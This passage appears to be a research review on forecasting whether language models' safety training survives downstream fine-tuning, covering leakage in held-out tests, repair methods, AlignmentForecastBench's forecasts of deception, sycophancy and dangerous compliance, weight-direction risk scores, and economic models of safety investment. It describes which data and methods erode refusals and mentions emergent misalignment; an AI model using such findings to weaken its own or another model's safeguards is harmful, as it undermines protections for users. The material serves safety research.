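Model names and descriptions do not always reveal which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers statistical tests that compare two models' weights to check whether they were trained from separate random initializations. The tests confirmed that a leaked Mistral model, miqu-70B, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Running such tests before the split would show which models have to stay on the same side of it.

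Comparing weights cannot detect every connection between models. Ai2 used Qwen 3 32B to write the preferred answers for Olmo 3 Think, and Hsiung and colleagues trained Gemma on safety answers from Llama 2. The models in each pair have different ancestors but share some of their training signal. If a rule fitted to one predicts the other well, the shared answers may be the reason. A strict test would also keep models with the same source of safety answers on the same side of the split between fitting and held-out data.

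Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of grade-school mathematics problems.

If a team randomly assigns 60% of prompts to the fit and a held-back prompt has one near-copy, there is a 60% chance that the copy is in the fitting data. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is there rises to 94%. The team can avoid this overlap by grouping prompts by meaning and assigning each group entirely to the fitting data or the held-back data. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, since two requests with slightly different wording can test the same refusal.

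*Refnd* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of leakage on predictions of how strongly short proteins act against microbes. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.60 for a linear model and 0.66 for a neural network. In one such split, 1,494 of the 1,725 test proteins closely resembled proteins in the training data. When related proteins stayed on the same side of the split, both correlations fell to about 0.51. Leakage had therefore inflated the apparent accuracy of both models and made the neural network look like the better choice.

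### Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, held back prompts. Their method repairs fine-tuned models with a direction taken from the developer's aligned model. In the main version, they calculate it much as Abu Shairah and colleagues did, from average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, but with a separate vector v of length 1 for each layer. They then change certain weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

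W′ = W + λ · v · (vᵀW)

This strengthens whatever part of the matrix's output already points along v, by 20% when λ is 0.2.

Han and Takahashi studied 14 models, nine based on Llama 3.2 1B and five on Qwen3 1.7B, most of them fine-tuned and published by other people. The prompts came from 15 public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used about 60% of the prompts to find the direction and about 40% for the test. They set λ without using the held-back scores.

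The table shows the main version's average scores on the held-back prompts, where higher is always better.

| Score out of 100 | Llama, aligned | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, repaired | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
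| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

Han and Takahashi limit their claim to new prompts from the same benchmarks. The fine-tuned models were also new in one sense, because the direction came only from the aligned model. The results therefore support using the repair on other models from a lineage already tested, but Han and Takahashi did not test a direction from Llama on Qwen or the reverse. AdvBench, one of the benchmarks, contains near-duplicate prompts, so some held-back prompts probably had near-copies among those used for the estimate. This may matter little, since one direction per layer cannot encode thousands of individual prompts.

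The choice of fitting prompts mattered more. The harmless prompts originally came from the benchmarks for over-refusal and general ability. Han and Takahashi replaced them with ordinary instructions from Alpaca for two models that had responded badly to the repair, a Llama model and a Qwen model. The repair had lowered their scores for answering harmless requests by 4.8 and 4.2 points respectively, but with the Alpaca instructions it raised them by 1.2 and 4.5. Using prompts from the test benchmarks had made the results on those benchmarks worse, so overlap between fitting and test data does not always raise a method's scores. The 60:40 split therefore measured the effect of only one source of fitting prompts.

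Holding back prompts also does not correct errors in the labels. Three language models judged each answer and the majority verdict became its label, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Using only one judge could change the measured average effect from a safety gain to a loss. Since the same judges label every answer, a shared bias would affect the held-back scores too.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair adapters by mixing some of their layers with those of a second adapter trained on safety data. To decide which layers to mix, they use the difference between the developer's aligned and base weights. They project each layer of the fine-tuned adapter using that difference and measure the cosine similarity between the layer's update before and after the projection. If it is below a threshold τ, the layer becomes

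α · (fine-tuned update) + (1 − α) · (safety update)

A higher τ changes more layers, which makes the model safer but can reduce its accuracy on the task.

For their main results, Djuhera and colleagues chose these settings using the full test sets. They describe this as standard practice because the two safety benchmarks, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, have no separate tuning set. They also used scores on the same benchmarks to choose the safety adapter from four candidates.

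To check for overfitting, the researchers repeated the threshold search for one case, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. They chose the threshold using 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The chosen threshold was about 0.7, the same as their general default, and they report that the test scores were consistent with the main results.

The check makes it unlikely that the main result for this model is due to chance in tuning. In the full test, the repair cut harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8% on DirectHarm and from 14.7% to 6.3% on HEx-PHI, while mathematics accuracy stayed at about 78%. The drop of almost 20 points on DirectHarm is also much larger than the roughly 5-point bias from picking the best of 20 noisy scores in the earlier example. Small differences between competing methods are less certain. The closest competitor on DirectHarm scored 11.9%, 3.1 points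 higher than the repair, and Djuhera and colleagues tuned the competitors on the full test sets too.

The 80% contained new prompts, but the researchers had already studied the model and had built the method and its default threshold while looking at results on the full benchmarks. A stronger test would freeze the threshold and apply it to a model lineage they had not used. That test would still measure how well the method repairs models, not whether it changes the same layers that the developer's safety training changed.

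### AlignmentForecastBench

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, held back models and training datasets at the same time. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, tests predictions of whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a certain problem more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with dangerous requests.

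To determine which cases were positive, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each problem, sampling 20 answers per question. Each question had one misaligned option. A case counted as positive only if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than its usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

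Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for testing. Every test case pairs a held-back model with a held-back dataset. Because they did not train every model on every dataset, this left 426 test cases, compared with 2,336 for fitting.

Their best forecaster is a logistic regression with four inputs. Two are how often the problem appeared in the fitting data and how often the model chose misaligned options before fine-tuning. For the other two, language models read the dataset and rate how consistently it pushes towards that problem and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general.

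The table gives results on the test cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1, so lower is better. Since 95 of the 426 cases were positive, a forecast of 22.3% for every case would have a Brier score of 0.173.

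| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, four inputs | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Past frequency of the problem only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Constant forecast of 22.3% | 0.500 | 0.173 |

Language models asked directly, without the four inputs, had an AUROC of at most 0.653. With the inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast. The regression's Brier skill score, which is calculated like out-of-sample R², is 1 − 0.134/0.173 = 0.23. A forecast based only on how common each problem is scores 0.12, so about half of the regression's improvement comes from knowing which problems are common and the rest mainly from reading the dataset.

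The model side of the split is less demanding than it looks, because most of the test models have smaller relatives in the fitting data. These are GPT-4.1, whose mini and nano versions were used for fitting, Qwen3.5 9B, and Nemotron 3 Super. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 comes from a developer with no model in the fit. The test therefore mostly measures how well the forecaster works on stronger models from families it was fitted on. The forecaster also distinguishes little between individual models, since three of its four inputs are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues describe it as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

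On a validation set of new datasets but familiar models, more flexible methods did better than the simple regression, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 against 0.92. Because that set contained no new models, Chen and colleagues chose between the methods by leaving out each of the 12 fitting models in turn, and the simple regression did best. It also did best on the final test, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77 for the others, so choosing by validation score would have given them a worse forecaster.

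They also found a leak in their design. A held-back dataset of health questions was one of the six harmless datasets used to set the threshold for a positive case. Recalculating the threshold without it made little difference. It changed 8 of the 426 answers, moved the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.799 and raised the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.140. These figures are for a version fitted without the validation data.

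The 426 cases contain only 27 pairs of a model and a dataset, because each pair appears with up to 16 problems. Chen and colleagues calculate a standard error of less than 0.03 for the AUROC by treating the cases as independent, which probably makes the result look too certain. When they drew 200 other random splits that held back both models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Pooling predictions from a cross-fitted version again gave an AUROC of 0.801, so the original result was not due to a lucky split, although a single split of this size could easily give an AUROC that is too high.

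AlignmentForecastBench has forecasters read a known dataset and predict harm from training that has not happened yet, so it does not test the recovery of past safety training. An outsider studying Qwen3 8B has the finished weights but not the data, and wants to know how much protection earlier training added. The two-way split would suit that problem too, with the outsider predicting S for a lineage and a safety dataset that were both absent from the fit. The difficult part would be building enough models with and without safety data to fill both sides of the split.

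## Predicting what survives further fine-tuning

A downstream developer who trains an aligned model on medical notes or booking requests may preserve, weaken or erase the effect of the upstream developer's safety fine-tuning. The surviving effect S_D measures how much of that effect remains. Nearly all studies of downstream training report a simpler measure, the change in the aligned model's own safety score, which researchers usually call safety drift.

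A short identity connects the two quantities:

S_D = S + [R(D(θA)) − R(θA)] − [R(D(θN)) − R(θN)]

The first bracket is the drift of the aligned model, and the second is the drift of the model trained without safety data. In the Gemma 2 9B experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, training on chat summaries raised the unsafe rate by 44 points in the aligned model and by 23.7 points in the model trained without safety data, so the safety effect shrank by only about 20 points.

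### One hundred models

Developers and regulators often rely on safety tests run before a model is adapted, which assumes the results still hold afterwards. In 2026, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* tested this assumption on 100 models. The models included widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and controlled adaptations of open models along with the original models. The tests covered general and field-specific safety.

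Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes that differed from model to model, and a model frequently improved on some safety benchmarks while getting worse on others. A forecast that "this model will become less safe" can be right on one benchmark and wrong on another, so the forecaster has to name the benchmark in advance.

The controlled adaptations are better evidence that fine-tuning caused the changes than the popular medical and legal models are. Those models differ in data, method and starting point all at once, so they show that outcomes vary in practice, but not which of these differences is responsible. Someone who knows the data, method and starting model might still be able to predict the outcomes.

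The subject of further fine-tuning does not seem to be enough to predict how a model's safety will change. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical fine-tunes with their starting models. UltraMedical was consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which each combination of model and subject received one pass of harmless LoRA training. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases, but the size of the fall varied widely with both model and subject. The paper recommends measuring each model before deployment rather than inferring its change in safety from the subject.

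Two datasets on the same subject can also have different effects. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports training chat models on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages, with personal details removed or left in. On SORRY-Bench, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after fine-tuning, and the damage was worst when the personal details stayed in. A forecaster told only that the data was "customer support" could not have distinguished the two cases.

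### The starting model and the training method

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, varied the starting model and the method while using the same harmless conversation datasets. They chose popular options after collecting descriptions of about 835,000 models from Hugging Face. All four methods train a small number of added values and leave the original weights fixed:

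- LoRA
- IA³, which learns vectors that rescale signals inside the model
- prompt tuning, which learns vectors that go in front of the user's text
- P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning with a more flexible template

The team tested the resulting 235 models on eleven categories of hazard. The table lists the results alongside what each developer had disclosed about its safety training.

| Starting model | Safety training described by the developer | Safety after harmless fine-tuning |
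|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Filtered pretraining data, then SFT and DPO on unsafe and borderline prompts | Comparatively stable |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Post-training data chosen partly for safety, with reinforcement learning | Modest gains |
| Gemma 7B | No specific safety stage, though safety influenced the choice of data | Steepest decline |
| Mistral 7B | None | Most variable |

More thorough upstream training may last longer, but the four models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and much else, so comparing them can't establish this. Mistral's results provide little evidence about survival because, according to its model card, it "does not have any moderation mechanism", so it had hardly any safety effect to lose.

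The fine-tuning method also mattered. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or improve safety, whereas prompt tuning and P-tuning more often reduced it. Prompt tuning and P-tuning change none of the model's weights, so comparing the weights before and after would show no difference, and deleting the learned vectors would restore the aligned model exactly. The effect of safety training can therefore be missing from a product's behaviour while remaining intact in its weights. Such cases are rare. Of the roughly 50,000 public adapters whose settings Taraghi and colleagues could read, 96% used LoRA and about 2% used one of the two prompt methods.

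They also trained 96 models on code. Coding data lowered safety overall, but in matched comparisons its effect did not differ significantly from that of conversational data. Some categories, such as child abuse and adult content, were more sensitive than others, so the averages understate some of the damage.

The good results for LoRA are hard to reconcile with *SafeTune*, where 15 of 16 LoRA-trained models refused less. The training data may explain the difference, since Taraghi and colleagues used conversations whose answers came from other language models, and some of those answers may have been cautious. The measures also differ, and a model can refuse less often without giving more harmful help.

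### Movement in a harmful direction

The size of a weight change alone does not predict how much it will damage safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares an ordinary instruction fine-tune with two random updates that matched its size in each part of the model. The fine-tune raised the measured unsafe rate in Korean by 14.1 points, while the random updates changed it by 0.3 and −0.3 points, well within the noise.

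The direction of an update seems to matter more than its size, though a random update might keep the unsafe rate down by breaking the model. In Altaf's experiment, random noise wrecked Qwen3 0.6B's arithmetic. But two other results make general damage a less likely explanation for the fine-tune's effect. A quarter of the fine-tune's update raised the unsafe rate by 4.0 points with no detectable loss on the task. Training Tiny Aya Global to summarise news improved its summaries but still raised the rate by 4.5 points.

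Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to identify that direction in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). They train one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the original model's weights from each copy's weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction, which they scale to length 1. The model became steadily less safe as they moved its weights along the danger direction, and steadily safer as they moved them along the safety direction.

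They then followed Qwen3 8B through training on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the general instruction dataset. If θ_t stands for the weights after t steps, the distance travelled towards danger is

d(t) = (θ_t − θA) · v_danger

This distance rose throughout training, while the distance along the safety direction stayed near zero. The safety score, which comes from a reward model, fell from about 5 to below 1.

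The score fell unevenly. It dropped only from 5 to 4 as d rose from 0 to 6, then collapsed even though d was growing more slowly. Extrapolating from the early rate would have predicted that losing three more points would take another 18 units of d. Wang and colleagues connect this to a safety basin, a region of the weights within which a model tolerates change. Forecasting a collapse would require knowing how far the model is from the edge of that region.

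The comparison of directions is also confounded by training method, because the danger copy and the model trained on Dolly both went through supervised fine-tuning, while the safety copy went through DPO. Some of the apparent movement towards danger may therefore be a general effect of supervised fine-tuning on the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues saw something similar when the update from harmful training overlapped most with the update from mathematics. A third direction, from supervised training on safe answers, would help to separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from movement towards danger.

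### A risk score for each example

The same directions give every training example a score. For example z, the method takes one training step and records the resulting update to each weight matrix m, scaled to length 1, as u_m(z). The score is

risk(z) = Σ [u_m(z) · v_danger,m − u_m(z) · v_safety,m]

with the sum running over the matrices. Suppose a model has one matrix with two weights, and that danger points along the first and safety along the second. An example with the update (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. An example with the update (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so it carries more risk. Without the scaling, short answers tended to get high scores even when they did no more harm.

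For small steps, an example scores as risky if its answer is more likely under the unsafe copy than under the starting model, and by a wider margin than under the safe copy. A harmless example can therefore score high if its wording or format resembles the unsafe copy's answers, even though a filter for harmful content would not flag it.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on three models and two datasets. They report that it works across model architectures and sizes, and when training changes from LoRA to full fine-tuning. Most repair methods have weaker evidence that they work on new models, but three models is still a small sample. The score also ranks examples instead of predicting a refusal rate, so a developer could use it to choose the safer half of a dataset without learning whether the resulting model would refuse 80% of harmful requests or 30%.

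### Rebound and drive

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the model's answers instead of its weights. They define alignment as the probability that an answer falls in an approved set, which for harmful requests could be the set of refusals. Their central equation gives the change in this probability after a small step of supervised fine-tuning. In words,

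change in alignment ≈ learning rate × average of [p · (1 − p) · (rebound + drive)]

Here p is the probability that the answer will be aligned, given what the model has written so far. The average covers test prompts, training examples and positions in the answer. The full equation also includes how strongly a training step in one context shifts the logits in another.

Drive is the pull of the new data. It is positive if the training text resembles the model's aligned answers more than its unaligned ones, and negative if the reverse is true. Rebound comes from the model's existing habits. In the simplest version, where learning carries over fully between contexts,

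rebound = −p · C_aligned + (1 − p) · C_unaligned

C measures how concentrated the next word is among answers of the same kind. It is 1 if they all continue with the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that compliant answers open with one of ten equally likely words, refusals never open with those words, and answers in the new training data open only with them.

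| Model before the step | Rebound | Drive | p(1 − p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 98%, one opening word | −0.978 | −0.100 | 0.0196 | −0.021 |
| Refuses 90%, one opening word | −0.890 | −0.100 | 0.0900 | −0.089 |
| Refuses 50%, one opening word | −0.450 | −0.100 | 0.2500 | −0.138 |
| Refuses 90%, four opening words | −0.215 | −0.100 | 0.0900 | −0.028 |
| Refuses 90%, trained on its own answers | −0.890 | +0.890 | 0.0900 | 0.000 |

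The product is more than six times as large at 50% as at 98%. Safety would therefore erode slowly at first and then quickly, roughly as it did in the Qwen3 8B run, although the reward-model score there was not a probability. Refusals that vary in wording erode about a third as fast as uniform ones. In the last row, the model already matches its training data, so the two forces cancel. This fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that training a model on its own answers did comparatively little damage.

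Huang, Chen and Dong tested the predictions on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment (where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely). Later training reversed alignment in all three settings. In controlled safety experiments, the rebound was stronger when the training data was less varied, as the theory predicts.

These tests support the direction of the effects more than their size. The equation assumes small steps and a stable pattern of influence between contexts. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of base models for a limited time, so later training reversed alignment they had added themselves, not alignment from a developer's long post-training. No rule was fitted to some models and then applied to others. To forecast how fine-tuning would affect a released model, someone would have to calculate both forces from that model and the planned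 data, then compare the predicted refusal rate with the actual rate after training.

### Influence without inheritance

A safety effect can disappear from a model's answers and still influence later training. Huang, Chen and Dong call one example the rehearsal priming effect. After later fine-tuning had weakened a model's alignment, renewed alignment training worked much faster than it had the first time. Two adapted models might therefore both refuse 20% of harmful requests, making S_D zero, even though the one with earlier safety training needs far fewer examples to recover.

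Upstream choices can also affect what downstream developers must give up to remove a property. In an experiment on fairness in AI supply chains, a downstream developer could undo a property that the upstream developer had built in, but only by accepting a trade-off. Suppose that undoing such a property lowers accuracy on the downstream task by three points. Developers who need those points will keep the property, and others will remove it. The upstream choice then changes how many products have the property, even though no product is certain to inherit it. How many developers would accept that loss depends on their incentives.

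Preserving a property during fine-tuning can also reduce performance on the target skill. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a method for choosing training examples that improve a target skill while limiting changes elsewhere. In a medical setting, most of the examples that helped with exam questions also moved the model along directions that affected other behaviour, including truthfulness, so limiting the side effects lowered medical accuracy. In another setting, the useful examples were easier to separate, and the method did best on the target skill while also improving general knowledge. Whether a downstream developer has to choose between safety and performance may therefore depend on the dataset.

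### What a forecaster needs to know

The most important factor in predicting what survives is whether the downstream developer adds safety examples. Arazzi and colleagues showed with their adapters that mixing safety examples into specialist data can nearly eliminate unsafe answers. A forecast based only on the upstream model cannot account for this.

The forecaster also needs the training examples, or at least a representative sample, because a subject label such as "medical" or "legal" is a weak substitute. The risk score, the drive in the alignment equation, and the similarity between safety data and downstream data that Hsiung and colleagues used all depend on the wording of the answers.

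The method and length of training also affect how much safety survives. A short trial run can be misleading. Qwen3 8B lost little of its safety in the first phase of training and most of it later, so a developer who stopped a trial early would have been wrongly reassured. Running the trial to the end gives a reliable answer, but it can't serve as a forecast because the training is already done.

Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change harmful compliance by several points, so some uncertainty remains even with complete information. A forecast made before training should therefore give a range for a specified test, judge and language.

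Usually only the downstream developer has this much information, and they can test the finished model instead. Forecasts are more useful earlier, when a developer is choosing between datasets or starting models. Upstream developers and regulators cannot know each later use, so they would need forecasts for a realistic mix of uses. The settings of public adapters on Hugging Face are a reasonable place to start.

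All of this concerns the adapted model's behaviour. Forecasting S_D also requires knowing how a model trained without the safety data would respond to the same fine-tuning. Researchers can measure this for one stage of one model, because Ai2 has two supervised versions of Tülu 3 8B, one trained with safety datasets and one without. They could fine-tune both on the same medical, legal and coding data, with several seeds each, and compare their refusals. Repeating this for a few dozen datasets would show whether risk scores or similarity predict the surviving effect or only the drift.

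## Fitting economic models of upstream and downstream safety work

Economists have begun to model how the developer of a general-purpose model and the firms that adapt it divide safety work. Their conclusions depend on how much upstream safety training helps downstream users. If it helps little, each firm has to do most of its own safety work instead of relying on the developer to do most of it for everyone.

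### Tsoy's model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much of its own safety data to add, and the firms compete for customers. Only the firms pay when a chatbot does harm, for example by giving unqualified legal advice, but the provider can charge more for a safer language model. The paper covers everyday errors like this one, but not catastrophic risks.

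A firm's effective amount of safety data is

effective data = k + (n + 1)^ρ

and its cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of safety examples the provider trains on.
- k is the number of safety examples the firm adds.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples transfer to the firm's task.
- a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, including any safety costs that more data cannot remove.
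- b is the extra unit cost when neither side adds safety data.
- β, which is positive, sets how fast that extra cost falls as effective data grows.

The 1 added to n stands for the model's baseline safety before any of this training.

About 10,000 upstream examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own if ρ is 0.5, and as much as 10 if ρ is 0.25. The provider's examples serve every firm at once, so with 200 firms they replace 20,000 downstream examples in the first case and 2,000 in the second. If every example costs the same and firms still add some of their own, Tsoy's formula for the upstream amount that maximises the whole industry's profit gives about 10,000 examples for ρ = 0.5 and fewer than 200 for ρ = 0.25.

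The provider will usually choose less than this, because it pays for all of its data but receives only part of the benefit through fees. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it would choose about 2,500 examples instead of 10,000.

While firms still add their own data, ρ affects who does the work but not how safe the products are. Each firm tops up its effective data to the same target,

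target = (β · b · A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of one downstream example and A measures how strongly a firm's profit depends on its unit cost. If b·A/λ is one million, the target is about 10,000 for β = 0.4 and 1,900 for β = 0.8. An economist therefore needs both numbers, ρ to predict the division of work and β to predict the total.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about regulation. In its economic model, a generalist builds an AI model, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue. Each can invest in safety and performance. In the simplest version, only safety matters and costs are quadratic, so doubling an investment quadruples its cost.

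Write s0 for the safety level the generalist reaches and s1 for the level of the final product. If the two split revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their payoffs are

generalist: s1/2 − s0²

specialist: s1/2 − (s1 − s0)²

Without regulation, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25 to safety, and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist still earns slightly more by doing all the work (0.005) than by leaving the market. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A floor of 0.38 reduces safety further, to 0.38. Floors below 0.375 have no effect, because the generalist gains nothing by changing its investment.

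Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that in the safety-only game, some weak downstream rule backfires under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. In the fuller game, the result holds at any costs for which both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Regulating only the generalist never backfires in their model, and regulating both companies can help everyone, because each wants the other to invest more and the rule guarantees that it will. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.25.

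In Tsoy's model, a downstream rule never reduces safety. A safety floor has no effect if it is below the firms' own target, and a higher one makes products safer without reducing the provider's investment, although a very strict floor could make firms abandon the language model.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Judging by the equations, a more specific reason may be that only Tsoy's downstream firms make up for missing safety work without a rule. In the earlier model's safety-only game without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 however little the generalist has done, so a generalist who cuts back gets a less safe product and less revenue. A safety floor forces the specialist to fill the gap, which makes cutting back attractive. Tsoy's firms always top up to their target, so a weak rule gives the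 provider no new opportunity to cut back. The exact power law seems less important, since Tsoy finds similar investment behaviour for any smooth cost that falls with more data at a diminishing rate.

A regulator would want to know whether downstream developers add less safety data when they start from a safer model. Public model descriptions are weak evidence of this. Han and Takahashi chose fine-tuned models from Hugging Face partly by how many other models people had built on the same base, then reviewed the descriptions by hand. They warn that their sample is not random and favours publicly documented models. Developers who document their models well may also do more safety work, and developers may use safety data without mentioning it in their descriptions.

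Neither paper fits its parameters to data. Laufer and colleagues set their parameters by hand and call it "prohibitive" to assess each regulatory option empirically. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article about a later version of the work, Laufer stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### What public data can identify

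Outsiders cannot see a firm's costs, but they can measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Tsoy assumes that safety costs rise in proportion to the number of accidents, so the harmful-answer rate h should follow the same curve:

h = h_min + H / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

Here h_min is the rate that would remain with unlimited safety data, and H is the part that data can remove. Fitting this curve could recover ρ and β. Recovering a and b would also require knowing what each harmful answer costs the firm.

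Most public experiments vary only the upstream data. When k = 0, the denominator becomes (n + 1)^(ρβ), so all pairs of ρ and β with the same product fit equally well. For two pairs whose product is 0.2, the table shows the remaining removable cost as a share of b.

| Upstream n + 1 | Downstream k | ρ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | ρ = 0.25, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
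| 1 | 50 | 0.207 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.135 | 0.038 |

Upstream data alone cannot distinguish the two pairs, no matter how much is used. Adding 50 downstream examples to 10,000 upstream examples can, because it reduces the remaining cost by about 15% for the first pair and 76% for the second. Runs that use only downstream data are even more informative because they depend on β but not on ρ.

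### A rough fit to Gemma

In the Gemma 2 9B experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, the unsafe rates were 61.3%, 17.7%, 10.7% and 8.3% with none, 1,000, 5,000 and about 7,700 safety examples. If h_min is zero, the first and last rates give

ρβ = ln(61.3 / 8.3) / ln(7,701) = 0.22

Using the 1,000-example result instead gives 0.18. That value predicts 13.3% for 5,000 examples and 12.3% for 7,700, too high by 2.6 and 4.0 points. Sampling error could plausibly explain misses of this size, but the estimate of ρβ also rises steadily with n, which suggests the curve has the wrong shape.

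One likely cause is the unit in which the formula counts data. With no upstream data, a single downstream example raises the effective amount of data from 1 to 2. That example would remove 24% of the removable harm if β is 0.4 and 43% if β is 0.8, which is implausible. The unit also changes what ρ means. If ρ is 0.5 and we count single examples, 10,000 upstream examples are worth 100 downstream ones. If we count batches of 1,000, they are worth (10 + 1)^0.5 = 3.3 batches, or 3,300 examples.

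A fit should therefore estimate the batch size s as well:

effective data = k/s + (n/s + 1)^ρ

With s = 20, the Gemma results fit much better. Estimating ρβ from the 1,000-example model gives 0.32, which predicts rates of 10.7% and 9.3% for the two larger sets, against measured rates of 10.7% and 8.3%. However, s = 20 was chosen after seeing all four results, so this is not a successful held-out test. It does show that the estimate of ρβ depends heavily on the unit s, which neither theory nor current data determines.

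The product ρβ also depends on what data the downstream developer trains on. With single examples as the unit again, the full safety set gives a product of 0.05 after further training on chat summaries and 0.02 after general instructions. After training on harmful examples, the safety effect was slightly negative, which no positive value of ρβ can produce. Tsoy defines ρ as transfer to a particular firm's task, so it may differ between tasks. But the formula has no term for downstream training that erodes safety, so a fitted ρ would mix that erosion with poor transfer.

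### Runs that would separate ρ from β

A suitable experiment would vary the amounts of upstream and downstream safety data. Researchers could take a small base model and train versions with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 upstream safety examples. They would then train each version on the same downstream task with 0, 50, 500 or 5,000 safety examples relevant to that task. With five random seeds per combination, the experiment takes 20 upstream runs and 80 downstream runs.

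The amount of general data should stay the same throughout. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 pairs of harmful requests and safe answers and raised the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The safety gains shrank, while general ability held up better. Tsoy's formula has no term for general data, so a change in its amount would look like a change in ρ or β.

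Test prompts should come from the firm's own field, because the accidents Tsoy models happen in the firm's product. For a travel chatbot, they might include requests for legal advice about a cancelled booking. They should also include harmless requests, to test Tsoy's assumption that extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful. If the chatbot starts refusing to change bookings, the firm loses money, and the formula omits that loss.

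The experiment could easily separate the two pairs in the table. Suppose data can remove 60 percentage points of harm and h_min is zero. With 50 downstream examples and no upstream ones, the predicted harmful rate is 12.4% under the first pair and 2.6% under the second. If the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points, as in the earlier examples, five seeds and 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 1.7 points. The predictions differ by 9.8 points, nearly six times the standard error.

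The full grid has 16 combinations, which is enough to test the curve's shape. Four combinations, with and without each kind of data, would not be enough, because the curve has five unknown parameters (h_min, H, ρ, β and s) and could probably match four results closely even if it were wrong.

### Testing the fit

A split-sample test should hold back whole combinations of n and k, with all five seeds of a combination on the same side of the split. The most useful ones to hold back have large amounts of both kinds of data, because they test whether the two amounts really add up as Tsoy assumes. An alternative is that each kind of data reduces harm by its own factor:

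h = H / ((n + 1)^p · (k + 1)^q)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, this alternative matches Tsoy's curve for ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 exactly whenever the amount of upstream or downstream data is zero. With 500 downstream examples and no upstream data, both curves predict a harmful rate of 5.0%. Adding 10,000 upstream examples lowers the predicted rate to 4.6% in Tsoy's version and 0.8% in the alternative. Fitting the curves only to runs with one kind of data therefore could not show which is right.

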